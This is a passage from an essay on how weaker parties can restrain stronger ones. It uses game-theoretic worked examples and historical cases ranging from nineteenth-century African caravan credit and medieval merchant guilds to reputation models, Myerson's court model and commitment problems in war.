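A stronger party that comes and goes is harder to restrain. In west central Africa in the later nineteenth century, caravans of traders, typically 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to obtain ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for European exporters on the coast. According to Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), the caravans were often stronger than the villages they visited, because the traders were the villagers' only source of firearms and supplied few. Most villages had no defences. A caravan could also escape to the coast with whatever it stole, while the villagers stayed where their resources were. Refusing to trade with a caravan that had robbed them would not stop it from robbing them again.

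Leeson models the problem as a game in which the village first decides how much to produce, and the caravan then trades, plunders or stays at home. Suppose the caravan gains 10 from plundering a well-stocked village, 6 from trading with it, and 4 from staying at home. If the village has only enough for its own needs, the caravan gains 2 from plundering it and 1 from trading with it on the spot. (The numbers are invented, but their order is Leeson's.) The caravan will plunder a well-stocked village and stay at home if the village has no surplus. Villagers who foresee this produce only what they need, and both sides lose the gains from trade.

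Credit solved this problem. The traders handed over cloth, tobacco or alcohol, and the villagers then went out to collect the ivory, wax or rubber they owed. The caravan could not steal goods that had not yet been collected. If the return cargo was worth 6 and the caravan had to wait for it, trading on credit was worth 6δ. That is better than staying at home if δ is above 4/6, or about 0.67. The caravan had to be patient enough to wait for one delivery, but it did not need to expect a long relationship.

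This reverses the order of moves in the trust game, because the stronger party paid first and had to wait. The caravan could still use force if it returned and the villagers didn't have what they owed. One trader took ten men and ten goats from a chief who could not pay his debt. But a debt also gave the trader a reason to keep the villagers alive and, Leeson argues, to deter other caravans from robbing them. In Emerson's terms, the villagers had removed the trader's other source of ivory, which was robbery.

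The arrangement worked badly where a village's wealth consisted of cattle and slaves, which the villagers could not leave in the forest until a buyer had paid. If such a village was worth 5 to plunder, only caravans with δ above 5/6 would prefer to trade. Leeson argues that these villages covered part of the risk by demanding tribute before trading. A caravan with δ at 0.95 valued the trade at 5.7, so it would pay up to 0.7 for permission. If the village lost 5 each time it was plundered and one caravan in ten was a plunderer, a tribute of about 0.56 from each of the others would cover the loss. If one in five was a plunderer, the village would need 1.25 from each of the others, more than any of them would pay. Villages often asked for things they could consume at once, such as an ox or alcohol, or for European novelties that no other trader would want to steal.

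Leeson's evidence comes from the reports of about 20 European travellers, many of them traders. One wrote that a trader in the region had to give credit to have any success. Another described traders waiting months or years for villagers to bring what they owed. The timing also fits, since credit appears rarely in accounts from the first half of the century, when slaves were a main object of trade, and often in those from the second half, after Portugal had banned first the slave trade and then slavery in Angola and traders had turned to ivory, rubber and wax. By the end of the century, producers in the remote interior supplied nearly $4 million a year of legitimate exports from Angola alone. *African Political Economy*, which gives a shorter account of the same episode, dates it to roughly 1850–1910.

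These reports are better evidence that credit was common than of why it was. Villagers who had to spend months hunting elephants might have wanted payment in advance even from a harmless buyer, and one traveller said that people would otherwise have had little inclination to gather anything. The change in goods can also support that explanation, because rubber and ivory take time to collect. The reports also don't give rates of robbery with and without credit. Caravans went on plundering, and some leaders encouraged their men to live off the villages along the route. Leeson also allows that some caravans may have had a local monopoly, which could have left villagers little better off than if they hadn't traded. In other places competition seems to have helped the villagers, since one traveller complained that they already had so much cloth that they would sell nothing or asked more than he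 could afford. The people whom the traders bought as slaves gained nothing from credit or competition.

### When the weaker party can leave

Unlike subjects and villagers, who had to find leverage without leaving, an employee or a tenant may be able to go elsewhere. That possibility limits what the stronger party can take, even if nobody leaves. Ertürk (2016), in *Asymmetric Power and Market Failure*, models two traders who meet repeatedly and must share the costs of dealing with each other. His example of a weaker trader is an undocumented labourer who cannot realistically go to court when her employer cheats her of a day's wages.

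Suppose two parties each get 10 a round if they cooperate. If each instead tries to shift burdens onto the other and they are equally powerful, each gets 6. If one is stronger and can shift a further 5 onto the other, it gets 11 and the weaker party gets 1. The stronger party prefers this to cooperating, even though their total falls from 20 to 12. The weaker party puts up with it as long as it would get less than 1 by leaving, so the stronger party can do this every round.

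With a fallback of 3, the weaker party would leave if the stronger one shifted more than 3. The stronger party could then get at most 9 by exploiting it, but would get 10 by cooperating. In this example, any fallback above 2 is enough to make the stronger party cooperate. The weaker party then gets 10, far more than its fallback is worth, so a modest alternative can help it a great deal without being used. Ertürk then lets the weaker party resist and search for something better as the relationship continues. When jobs become scarcer and the search less promising, the stronger party shifts more of the costs onto the weaker party.

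The stronger party may also gain from the weaker party's leverage. Ertürk (2010), in *Asymmetric Power and the Commitment Problem of the Powerful*, illustrates this with a shopkeeper who raises the price of umbrellas during a rainstorm and loses customers for good. Fear of a backlash would have prevented the mistake. But the example depends on customers having another shop to go to. And an employer with many applicants can lose workers all year without suffering much.

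Rivalry between strong parties helps a weaker one when they compete for its willing cooperation, but can harm it when they compete merely to control it. Competition among Olson's roving bandits, for example, leaves people with no reason to produce anything. In a theoretical model, McGuire and Azfar (2002, *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*) find that an autocratic government has the advantage over a democratic one when they compete peacefully to govern the same jurisdiction. The democratic government shuts down in the interests of its own voters, although the autocrat makes everyone except himself worse off.

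In *Avoiding the Bullies*, Foley, Smead and colleagues (2021) simulated groups of 20 individuals of unequal strength. Each individual chooses another to visit, and the two contest a resource. Each plays either hawk, which is aggressive, or dove, which gives way. A hawk does best against a dove, two doves share, and two hawks fight. Fights are harmful, but the higher-ranked hawk receives a reward, *f*, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the inequality of power. Individuals gradually learn whom to visit and how to behave as visitor and as host.

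When power is equal, the group settles on a convention that avoids fights. Either hosts are aggressive and visitors give way, or the reverse. Everyone is sometimes a host and sometimes a visitor, so everyone gets a turn at the larger share. Once *f* passes the payoff a dove gets against a hawk, which was 0.4 in the main simulations, the top-ranked individual does better by always being aggressive. With random meetings, more and more individuals do the same as *f* rises. Near *f* = 0.7 the convention collapses, and the top half of the group always plays hawk while the bottom half always plays dove.

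When individuals can choose whom to visit, most of the group keeps to the convention even at the highest values of *f*. A few at the top, at most about 20%, still break it and end up with few or no visitors. The results in *Avoiding the Bullies* describe a competitive hierarchy, although its abstract says that none forms. Individuals learn to visit those they outrank, so everybody visits the lowest-ranked individual, which usually has to give way. Even that individual can be aggressive when it visits, because there are always hosts who give way.

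In this model nobody can turn a visitor away, so the only way to avoid a bully is not to visit it. In a further version, an individual's strength depends on its accumulated wealth. Successful cooperators attract visitors and grow stronger, then turn aggressive, lose their visitors and become weak again, so no individual stays on top and long-run inequality disappears. Without that link between wealth and strength, a bully keeps its power even when isolated. Avoidance therefore helps the weaker parties most when the stronger one gets its power from dealing with them, as a shop does but an army may not.

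Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off "client" fish, and they respond to both exit and retaliation. A cleaner would rather eat the client's protective mucus, which harms the client. The cleaner is usually much smaller, but it has the power to take mucus while the client holds still. A client that loses mucus may swim away or chase the cleaner. Chasing is useful if the client has no other cleaner within its range. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter tested both responses in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism* (2005). They gave cleaners plates that held fish flakes and prawn, which the cleaners strongly preferred. Whenever a cleaner ate prawn, they either withdrew the plate or chased the cleaner with it. After six learning trials, the cleaners had shifted significantly towards the flakes. The experiment shows that these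 responses can change a cleaner's behaviour, but their effect on the reef is an inference because the experiment used plates instead of client fish.

### Whether any of this is reciprocity

Much of this looks like returning good for good, as when subjects pay taxes and the ruler keeps the peace, or when the trader brings cloth and the village delivers ivory months later. These cases are reciprocity used as a strategy, but they are not evidence that the stronger party is disposed to reciprocate without recalculating its advantage each time.

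A ruler who reciprocates and a stationary bandit respond differently when the weaker party gives more and asks for nothing. If loyal subjects kept working just as hard however much the ruler took, a ruler disposed to repay them would tax them more lightly. The stationary bandit's best tax rate would rise to 100%, because taking more would no longer reduce what they produced. Olson compares him to a rancher who, unlike a wolf, makes sure his cattle have protection and water. The comparison is apt because the rancher's care is real and dependable, but he would still send the cattle to slaughter when that paid better.

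A weaker party can be confident of decent treatment if it knows that the stronger one needs its willing work, expects to be around to benefit from it and cannot easily get it elsewhere. That confidence is no longer justified if one of these conditions fails, as when a ruler learns that he has a year left or an employer finds a machine that does the job. Decades of good treatment are weak evidence about what either will do then, because a purely self-interested party would have behaved just as well while the need lasted.

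## Reputation and joint action by many weaker parties

Some stronger parties can replace any one of the weaker parties they deal with but still need them as a group. A landlord with a hundred flats, for example, hardly notices when one tenant leaves but still needs tenants. If prospective tenants hear how earlier ones were treated, a landlord who cheats one tenant can lose the business of many others.

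### Why a stronger party protects its record

Suppose a stronger party plays the one-shot trust game with 20 weaker parties, one after another, and each can see how it treated the earlier ones. Everyone knows which party is last, so backward induction rules out cooperation, just as it does between two partners whose dealings have a fixed end. This is puzzling because the stronger party seems to have a reason to behave well when later parties can see what it does. The economist Reinhard Selten found this puzzle in a similar game. Kreps and Wilson (1982) showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* that a small doubt about what the stronger party wants is enough to reverse the result.

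We can apply their method to the starting case of the trust game, where the threshold for relying is a two-in-three chance of fair treatment. Suppose the weaker parties think there is a one-in-ten chance that the stronger party is an honourable type, which always honours reliance. Otherwise it is an opportunist, which cares only about its own payoff. If an opportunist exploits anyone, it reveals its type and nobody relies on it again.

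The last weaker party relies on the stronger party only if it puts the chance that the stronger party is honourable at 2/3 or more, because an opportunist would certainly exploit it. The weaker party before it needs a chance of only 4/9, because an opportunist will sometimes honour its reliance in order to exploit the last one. The opportunist does this just often enough to bring the overall chance of fair treatment to 2/3. If the stronger party honours that reliance, then by Bayes' rule the chance that it is honourable rises to (4/9)/(2/3) = 2/3, which is what the last party needs. Each additional weaker party multiplies the requirement by 2/3, so with six left it is about 0.09, and a one-in-ten chance is enough.

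With 20 weaker parties, an opportunist treats each of the first 14 fairly and sometimes exploits parties from the fifteenth onwards. The early parties are right to rely on the stronger agent even though they think it is probably an opportunist. The parties learn nothing from its fair treatment of the first 14, because an honourable agent would behave the same way, so the fifteenth should still put the chance that the agent is honourable at one in ten.

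Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result for games in which both sides move at once. The long-lived party's Stackelberg strategy is the course of action it would most like to commit to. If its partners see any chance that it always acts this way, and it is very patient, it can expect to do about as well as it would by committing, or better, in every equilibrium.

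The stronger party can surprise its partners only a limited number of times. Each time it honours their trust when they put the chance of that below 2/3, they must raise their estimate that it is the honourable type by more than half. If that estimate starts at one in ten, this can happen at most five times, because a sixth rise would push it above 1. A party that always honours trust therefore loses at most five partners to doubt. The folk theorem allows almost any outcome between patient partners, whereas reputation models, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation Effects* notes, often make sharp predictions about payoffs.

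The result has to be modified when one side moves first, because observers may then be unable to tell different strategies apart. In the trust game, if nobody relies on the stronger party, nobody sees whether it would have honoured their trust. In one equilibrium, every weaker party declines to rely on the stronger party, so an honourable stronger party can never show that it is trustworthy.

### How power weakens a record

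A record restrains the stronger party only if later partners learn about its conduct. Here δ is the weight the stronger party gives to the next partner relative to this one. For the record to deter exploitation in the starting case, δ must still be at least 0.75 if every later party hears about it, 0.86 if half of them hear, and 0.97 if one in ten hears. A company that settles complaints in secret, or sues the people who make them, can therefore free itself to exploit people more often.

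Reports can also be unclear. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2015) shows that when partners observe conduct only imperfectly, the guarantee that reputation gives the stronger party does not hold in the long run. *When is reputation bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) describes games in which concern for reputation can hurt even an honest party, because the weaker parties may decline to take part and any conduct that would attract them may look like bad conduct. For example, a surgeon who rightly recommends an operation may look like one who operates for the fee.

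Reputation also depends on victims surviving and being free to speak. Jane could ask only the women who came back about its physicians, so the worst outcomes were the hardest to learn about. A stronger party that can kill or imprison those it harms may have a record made up mainly of reports from people it treated well. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) studies games in which events in one period can end the relationship, and finds that the standard predictions about reputation can fail in such games, including in the trust game.

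Finally, the stronger party must care about future partners. The 20 weaker parties in the example all knew how many were still to come. But when a firm is secretly preparing to close, its suppliers may keep relying on a record that the firm no longer has any reason to protect.

### A name for ruthlessness

Kreps and Wilson's own example is less comforting than the trust game. A monopolist faces a series of possible competitors, each of which gains ½ by entering the market if the monopolist gives way and loses ½ if the monopolist fights, say by cutting prices ruinously. A fight costs the monopolist 1, but it gains more than 1 whenever a competitor stays out. If the competitors think there is a one-in-ten chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting, the first 17 of 20 stay out. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, likewise found that attacking early entrants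 can be profitable overall, even if the attacks themselves lose money, because the resulting reputation deters others.

A landlord can use the same method against tenants who might contest an unfair charge. Spending £5,000 on lawyers to keep a £500 deposit makes sense if it stops the next hundred tenants from complaining. If the threat deters every tenant, the landlord never has to carry it out. A lack of disputes may therefore mean either that the landlord treats tenants fairly or that they are too frightened to object.

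Kreps and Wilson find that the challenger also has a reputation to protect when it is a single long-lived party and the monopolist is unsure of the challenger's aims. Both may then fight at a loss, each hoping that the other will give up first. A reputation for fighting is much more useful to a tenants' association than to a tenant who will move out next year.

### Why one merchant's boycott was not enough

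In or shortly before 1241, in the English town of Boston, a Flemish merchant accused an English trader of failing to repay a loan. English merchants broke into the Flemings' lodgings, beat them and took their money and silver. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) asked how a medieval ruler could convince foreign merchants that they would be safe from such treatment and from the ruler himself. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, a later version of the argument, retells the Boston case and gives the full model.

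The ruler taxes trade and pays to protect the merchants. In an invented example, 1,000 merchants visit each season and do 1,000 units of trade between them. The tax is 10% and protection costs 5%, so the ruler makes 50 a season. This is also the efficient volume of trade, the point at which one more merchant would add nothing to the total. (With *x* merchants, total trade is 2*x* − *x*²/1,000.) By withdrawing protection from one merchant, the ruler saves 0.05. What he loses depends on who stays away afterwards:

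| Who stays away | Trade lost each season | Ruler's loss each season |
|---|---|---|
| The cheated merchant | 0.001 | 0.00005 |
| The cheated merchant and nine friends | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| All 1,000 merchants | 1,000 | 50 |

The cheated merchant would have to stay away for 1,000 seasons to cost the ruler what the ruler saved by cheating him, because other merchants take over nearly all of the lost business. In Greif and colleagues' model itself, the merchants are so numerous that one merchant's absence costs the ruler nothing. The model therefore implies that no ruler, however patient, will protect everyone at the efficient volume of trade if the victims and their friends are the only ones who stay away.

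A guild changes this if it can tell every merchant to stay away. A ruler who cheated all 1,000 merchants would save 50 once and lose 50 in every later season, so he refrains if δ is at least 0.5. Cheating only a few is no more attractive if the chance that the guild finds out is at least the share of merchants he cheats.

But an embargo also gives merchants a reason to break it. When few merchants come, each is valuable to the ruler, so he can offer good terms and has reason to keep to them. In the example, if δ is two-thirds, about 667 merchants could trade safely during the embargo, each protected only by the threat to stay away if the ruler cheats, and they would carry 89% of the usual trade. The embargo would then cost the ruler less than 6 a season instead of 50, which is too little to deter him, so the guild must be able to make its own members keep the embargo. By the same figures,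 most of the trade could go on without any guild, which is needed only for the last 11%, or for more if merchants visit less often.

### What the guilds achieved

Joint action sometimes worked. Around 1050 the Muslim ruler of Sicily charged Jewish traders a 10% tariff rather than the 5% that Islamic law specified. The traders sent their goods to Tunisia instead, and after a year he removed the extra charge.

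In 1280 German merchants and most of the other foreign traders in Bruges moved their business to Aardenburg in protest at their treatment. Bruges agreed to new terms after two years. It then respected the rights of the well-organised Italians and Spaniards but ignored its agreement with the Germans. The German merchants' association, the Kontor, included only merchants who were in Bruges at the time, and it could not punish anyone in his home town.

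The German towns soon acquired that power. When Norwegians pillaged a German ship in 1284, the towns cut off exports of grain and other food to Norway and posted ships in the Danish Straits to stop smugglers. Bremen refused to take part, so the other towns shut its merchants out of every Kontor. A chronicler reported that famine forced the Norwegians to make amends, though presumably most of the hungry had nothing to do with the attack. In 1307 the Germans embargoed Bruges without the other foreign merchants' help, and this time the city kept to the agreements that followed.

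An embargo could also win a promise without making it credible. After the ruler of Tabriz confiscated the goods of Genoese merchants in 1340, Genoa stopped trading with the city until he promised compensation and better treatment. The merchants returned, but robbers took their goods and killed many of them. When a later ruler invited the Italians back, they stayed away because he could offer only his word.

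Dessí and Ogilvie, in *Social Capital and Collusion*, reject the view that merchant guilds arose to make foreign trade secure. They point out that most guilds were local associations that held monopolies in their own towns. Large ports had several foreign guilds, which competed with one another and sometimes fought. When the Pisans boycotted Sicily in 1137, the Genoese and Venetians went on trading there. When the ruler of Ceuta seized Genoese goods in 1231, Genoa sent its fleet instead of declaring an embargo. In their own model, rulers grant guilds monopolies because guilds can pay them taxes and lend them money, and outsiders bear the cost.

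The two accounts also differ over the German embargo on Bruges in 1358. *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State* emphasises that Cologne refused the privileges Bruges offered it to break the embargo, and that Bruges came to terms in 1360. Dessí and Ogilvie emphasise the smuggling, some of it by merchants from member towns, and the privileges that Kampen and Nuremberg later received for breaking the embargo. But they accept that Flanders suffered and that even a partial embargo by a large group could have some effect. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2011) also questions the theory. In its version of the model, a guild has to be able to limit its membership but doesn't need to force its members to observe an embargo.

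This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Greif and colleagues make. A group of merchants could sometimes make a ruler keep his word to its members if it carried enough of his trade and could stop them from making separate deals. It is much less clear whether guilds made trade safer overall. Dessí and Ogilvie find no evidence that granting protection to guilds made trade safer than granting it to individual merchants, and the guilds' own conflicts created danger.

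### The court that could bring down its leader

Rulers allowed foreign merchants to hold assemblies and elect their own consuls, even where the merchants could not have forced them to. Dessí and Ogilvie explain this by the revenue rulers gained from guilds. Another explanation is that a ruler who helps weaker parties organise against him can make promises they will believe. Myerson (2008) develops this second idea for a leader and the people who fight for him in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*.

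Myerson imagines an island that provides its ruler with an income. Challengers arrive at random, and the ruler needs captains to help him defeat each one. A captain will bear the cost of fighting only for a reward afterwards. But once the battle is over, the leader no longer needs the captains until the next challenger comes, so he is tempted not to pay. What restrains him depends on what the captains can do together:

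| Arrangement | What happens if the leader cheats one captain | Largest rival force against which he can recruit anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute rule | Only that captain deserts | About 12 |
| Weak court | All the captains find out and desert at the next battle | About 16 |
| Strong court | The captains' loss of confidence brings the leader down at once | About 38 |

In Myerson's worked example, with time counted in years, the island yields 90 a year, a challenger arrives every five years on average, each battle costs a captain 5, and everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. When both sides have 30 captains, each side has an even chance of winning, and a captain will fight for a promise of 2.5 a year. Thirty captains then cost 75 a year, which leaves the leader with 15.

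After a victory, continuing to pay the captains and having their help in later battles is worth 100 to the leader. If he stops paying, he can keep the whole 90 a year until the next challenger removes him, which is worth 360. The captains' threat to desert at the next battle is therefore too weak to make him pay, and nobody will believe his promise to do so. If the captains can remove him at once, cheating them would leave him with nothing, so he pays. He therefore gains by giving them the power to remove him. Before the battle, his bid for power is worth 50 with a strong court and nothing without one, because nobody would fight for him.

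The captains have to communicate, because each one's best choice depends on what the others will do. In the example, a leader with six captains could not make fighting for him worthwhile against a force of 30 even if he promised them the entire revenue. A captain should therefore desert if he expects the others to, but if he expects them to stay, he risks losing his own reward by leaving. The leader's mistreatment of a captain has to be common knowledge, which means that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. If each captain hears of it separately and thinks that he alone has heard, each may go on serving. A regular gathering makes common knowledge possible, since even one unexpected absence can alert everybody present.

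A leader can therefore protect himself by preventing his supporters from talking openly. Myerson mentions Ivan the Terrible and Stalin, who abused their courtiers and whose reigns of terror made it hard for anyone to act together. He regards such rulers as exceptions, because supporters who had foreseen the tyranny would not have helped them to power. But that does not protect supporters who misjudged the leader, or anyone who comes under his control later.

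His argument also assumes that the regime will eventually face a challenge. In the example, if a challenger came only once in 500 years on average, a weak court could support a leader only against rivals with fewer than four captains. With no challengers, the captains' threat not to fight would be worthless, and only a group that could remove the leader by itself would still have power over him.

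### Who protects the protectors, and from whom

A strong court protects its members, but Myerson notes that the leader may be able to cheat people the court regards as outsiders without losing the court's confidence. In the model, the income he shares with the captains comes from the island's peasants, who have no place at court. The captains also have a reason to keep newcomers out. If they ruled together and shared the revenue equally, they would want only 22 members when facing a rival force of 30, whereas a single leader would want 30. Guilds could behave in the same way, and the Hansa, the association of German trading towns, later crushed rival groups of traders to protect its own privileges.

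Members can also fail to support one another. When a ruler cheats a few merchants and they leave, the remaining merchants become more valuable to him, so they have less to fear and less reason to risk their own trade for the victims. A merchant who relies on a ruler because of the guild is therefore depending mainly on the other merchants to hear of his mistreatment, believe him and give up profitable business on his behalf.

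On Hardin's account, a merchant can still trust such a ruler, because the ruler values trade with the group and so his interests encapsulate the merchant's. But the ruler has that interest only as long as the group can punish him. In the 1280s an Italian in Bruges could rely on the city, but a German who took the Italian's experience as evidence of the city's good character would have been badly mistaken.

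## Promises made before power shifts

A weaker party's leverage may be temporary. Rebels who agree to hand in their weapons in return for seats in the government are strong on the day they sign but weak a year later. The government has to keep its side of the bargain then, when it has least to fear from breaking it.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon used it in 1995 to help explain why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would have. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that a large, rapid shift in power is the common underlying cause of several kinds of conflict.

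### Why a better bargain can fail

Suppose A and B share a prize worth 1 in each of two rounds. If they fight, each side loses 0.1, and the winner takes the prize in that round and any later one. A would win a fight in the first round with probability 0.6, but in the second with probability 0.1. In each round B proposes a division, and A can accept it or fight.

Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.1 to A. If A keeps the peace, B can offer at most the whole first prize, which is worth 1. In the second round, a fight would be worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to A, so B doesn't have to concede anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to A, so A fights.

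Both sides could have done better than by fighting, which leaves B with 0.7 and wastes 0.2. If A took all of the first prize and 0.2 of the second, A would have 1.2 and B would have 0.8. B would gladly promise this in the first round, but it would have no reason to give A the 0.2 in the second. A can foresee that, so the promise helps neither of them.

An employee can face the same problem. The only engineer who understands her company's software has leverage until she has trained her replacements. If the company promises her a share of later profits for training them, but nothing enforces the promise, she may refuse, even though both would have gained from the deal.

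In the two-round example, the result depends on who makes the offers. If A made the last offer, it could demand up to 0.2, because B would rather give that up than fight, and this would be enough for A to keep the peace. With a third round, A would do better by fighting, whoever made the offers. Fighting at once would be worth 1.7 to A, while peace would be worth at most 1 + 0.3 = 1.3, because from the second round on B could secure 1.7 of the remaining 2 by fighting.

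Under Powell's general condition, bargaining is sure to fail if the rising party's payoff from fighting grows by more from one round to the next than the two sides save by not fighting. In the three-round example, B's payoff from fighting grows by 0.6, from 1.1 to 1.7, and peace saves them only 0.2.

Fearon's model, as Powell summarises it, has no last round, and the declining party makes every offer. Let *k* be the fraction of the prize that fighting destroys and Δ the fall in the declining party's chance of winning. If both sides are patient enough, the declining party fights when

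Δ(1 − *k*) > *k*

A fall of just over 11 percentage points is enough if war destroys a tenth of the prize, but the fall has to be more than 50 points if war destroys a third. Powell admits in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that shifts of the required size may seem implausible, partly because a party that sees its power slipping can often compensate by spending more on arms.

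In the reputation models, the weaker parties hesitated because they did not know what kind of party they were dealing with. Better information would not help A here, since it already knows exactly what B will do. Powell points out that Britain became surer of Hitler's aims before it went to war in 1939, and that this made war more likely. He also argues that uncertainty is a poor explanation for long civil wars. A quarter of civil wars last ten years or more, and after the first few years each side usually has a good idea of the other's strength and resolve.

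Sometimes the weaker party causes the shift by relying on the stronger one. A state that bargains instead of attacking first gives its opponent the chance to do so. A state that gives up a strategic position such as the Golan Heights will have less to bargain with next time.

### What impunity costs the stronger party

In Hardin's account of trust, B considers A's interests because it wants their relationship to continue. If B can get what it wants whether or not A is willing, it can treat A badly without risking anything it values. Henry Farrell has argued for years that unchecked power destroys this kind of trust. In *Trust and interests* (Crooked Timber, 2007), he called it naive at best to ask people to trust those who have no self-interested reason to behave well, and he thinks the powerful mostly have little such reason.

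This also hurts B. Farrell argues in *Absolute power can be a terrible weakness* that absolute power implies absolute impunity, so nobody has a reason to believe an absolute ruler's promises. The ruler's threats also become less effective, because people give in to a threat only if they think giving in will make them safe. Suppose a ruler threatens to inflict a loss of 10 on a firm unless it pays 4. The firm should pay if that will end the matter. But if it expects the ruler to demand the same amount twice more, paying will cost it 12 in total, so it should refuse.

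Farrell's main example is Donald Trump's treatment of law firms and universities in 2025. He writes that firms which made deals with the administration ended up committed to far more than they had expected, and that Columbia University made large concessions only to face larger demands. He thinks Trump would have been stronger if he had kept to his deals. But Farrell also reports that after a prominent firm submitted, several others hurried to do the same because they feared having to resist alone. People who cannot count on each other may therefore give in even to someone whose promises they do not believe.

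Ansell, in *Donald Trump's Anti-Leviathan*, replies that it isn't clear Trump is trying to hold a coalition of elites together. If he isn't, the prospect of losing allies will not restrain him. Farrell's argument also works only if the ruler needs allies. Following Hardin and David Hume, Farrell holds that a tyrant can do little by his own strength and so depends on soldiers and police who choose to obey. A party that didn't need willing helpers would lose little if nobody believed its promises.

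Companies can face the disadvantage that Farrell describes. According to the American Marketing Association's *A New Look at Power and Efficiency Theories in Contracting* (2019), an imbalance of power mainly affects the price in a formal contract and has little effect on the other terms. A powerful firm that cannot commit credibly may prefer, as a second-best choice, an informal arrangement that lets it take value from the weaker firm when they renegotiate. A large customer's preference for flexible, informal terms is therefore not necessarily a sign of goodwill toward the weaker firm.

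### Slowing the shift or bargaining over it

A fall in power that leads to a fight when it happens at once may be manageable when it happens gradually. Suppose there are four rounds, B makes the offers, and A's chance of winning a fight falls from 0.6 to 0.3. To keep the peace in each round, B must pay A the difference between what fighting is worth to A now and what it will be worth in the next round:

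| Round | A's chance, gradual fall | B must pay | A's chance, sudden fall | B must pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

If A's power falls suddenly, the two fight in the first round, because B would have to give A 1.5 to prevent it and the prize is only 1. If A's power falls gradually, B can give A enough in every round. A then receives 2.3 in total, the same as it would have expected from fighting at once, with 1.6 of this coming in the first two rounds. A party that is losing leverage should therefore try to get most of its share early.

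B may be unable to slow its rise, but it can give up some of its power. Chadefaux (2011) asks in *Bargaining over power* why rising states would not do this to avoid a war. In the two-round example, suppose B scraps enough weapons to leave A with a 0.3 chance of winning in the second round. Fighting then would be worth 0.2 to A, so B would have to concede 0.2 in that round, and A would accept 0.9 now. B would end up with 0.9 in total, compared with 0.7 if they fight. Chadefaux proves that in his basic model, war never occurs when states can bargain over power this way, however large the shift would otherwise have been.

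States do bargain like this. During the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over Soviet missiles that would have strengthened the Soviet position once they were ready to use. In another of Chadefaux's examples, the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered his troops on 30 July 1914 to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border, but Germany declared war on France four days later. Chadefaux also finds that such bargaining can fail when third parties are involved, when one side values the future more than the other, or when the sources of a party's power also have other uses. Scrapping industry, unlike scrapping missiles, would make a state's people poorer.

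Alternatively, A can try to keep up with B. Hardin writes in *Distrust* that the United States and the Soviet Union kept their relationship stable for four decades through nuclear deterrence, which he describes as a kind of institutionalised distrust. But deterrence costs money every year, and Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if it expects deterring an attack for ever to cost more than trying to eliminate the threat.

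### Hostages and bonds

B can make its promise more credible by putting up something valuable that it will lose if it breaks its word. In the two-round example, A needs at least 0.1 from the second round. B could deposit 0.2 with a bank, which would pay the deposit to A if B broke its promise. A could then expect 1.2 from peace and would have no reason to fight.

The bank has to remain out of B's reach after the shift, because otherwise the deposit is no safer than B's word. B is already giving A the whole of the first prize, so the money for the deposit must come from elsewhere. Powell mentions loans and foreign aid as ways to increase what a party can offer now. But B may not repay a loan once it is stronger, so a loan solves the problem only if the lender has some hold over B that A lacks.

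A hostage is something B values that A can harm if B breaks its promise, such as a king's son living at a rival's court. It need not be worth anything to A, and B is safer if it isn't, because A then has no reason to keep it after B has done its part. But the hostage protects A only if A is still able and willing to harm it after the shift. If B could then send an army to take the son back, holding him would no longer protect A.

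Criminals can use themselves as hostages to one another. *How Violence Is a Source of Trust* (Farrell, 2013) quotes research on a clan of the Camorra, the Naples crime organisation. When the clan committed a murder, the boss had everyone in the firing squad shoot at the same time, at least once each. Each man then had reason not to inform on the others, since they could incriminate him too. The state would carry out the punishment, so the clan did not need to. But the method would not restrain a boss who had bought the police and the courts, because he would have risked nothing while his men incriminated themselves.

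### Sharing control

A promise about future decisions is easier to believe if A will help make those decisions. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson use this idea to explain the extension of the vote. A crowd that can threaten revolution this year may be unable to do so next year, so a promise of redistribution is of little value to it. The right to vote is more useful because it will still give the poor some power when they can no longer threaten revolution. Chadefaux also cites research on civil wars which finds that agreements between former enemies to share or divide military power improve the prospects for peace.

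Without such an arrangement, the rich can face the same problem as the poor. In another of Acemoglu and Robinson's models, which Powell describes, a poor majority governs during an economic crisis in which the rich could easily stage a coup. The government can cut taxes to zero now, but it cannot credibly promise to keep them low after the crisis, when the rich will probably be unable to threaten a coup. The rich therefore overthrow the government while they can.

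The political scientist Paine finds that sharing power does not always solve the commitment problem, because it can make a ruler's rivals more of a threat to him. A ruler may then refuse to share power even when he needs their support. He could safely offer them seats on a council that he can dissolve at will, but those seats would not protect them. In Myerson's model, the captains could believe their leader only because they could bring him down.

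### England after 1688

England after 1688 is the most famous case of a ruler who gained by accepting limits. Charles II had suspended payments to many of his creditors in 1672, and the Crown could dismiss judges who ruled against it. The revolution of 1688 drove out his brother, James II, and gave Parliament firmer control of public money. According to the Niskanen Center's *The Paradox of Power*, judges could now lose their posts only if they were convicted of a crime or removed by both houses of Parliament. Later kings had reason to respect these limits because Parliament's supporters had just removed a king.

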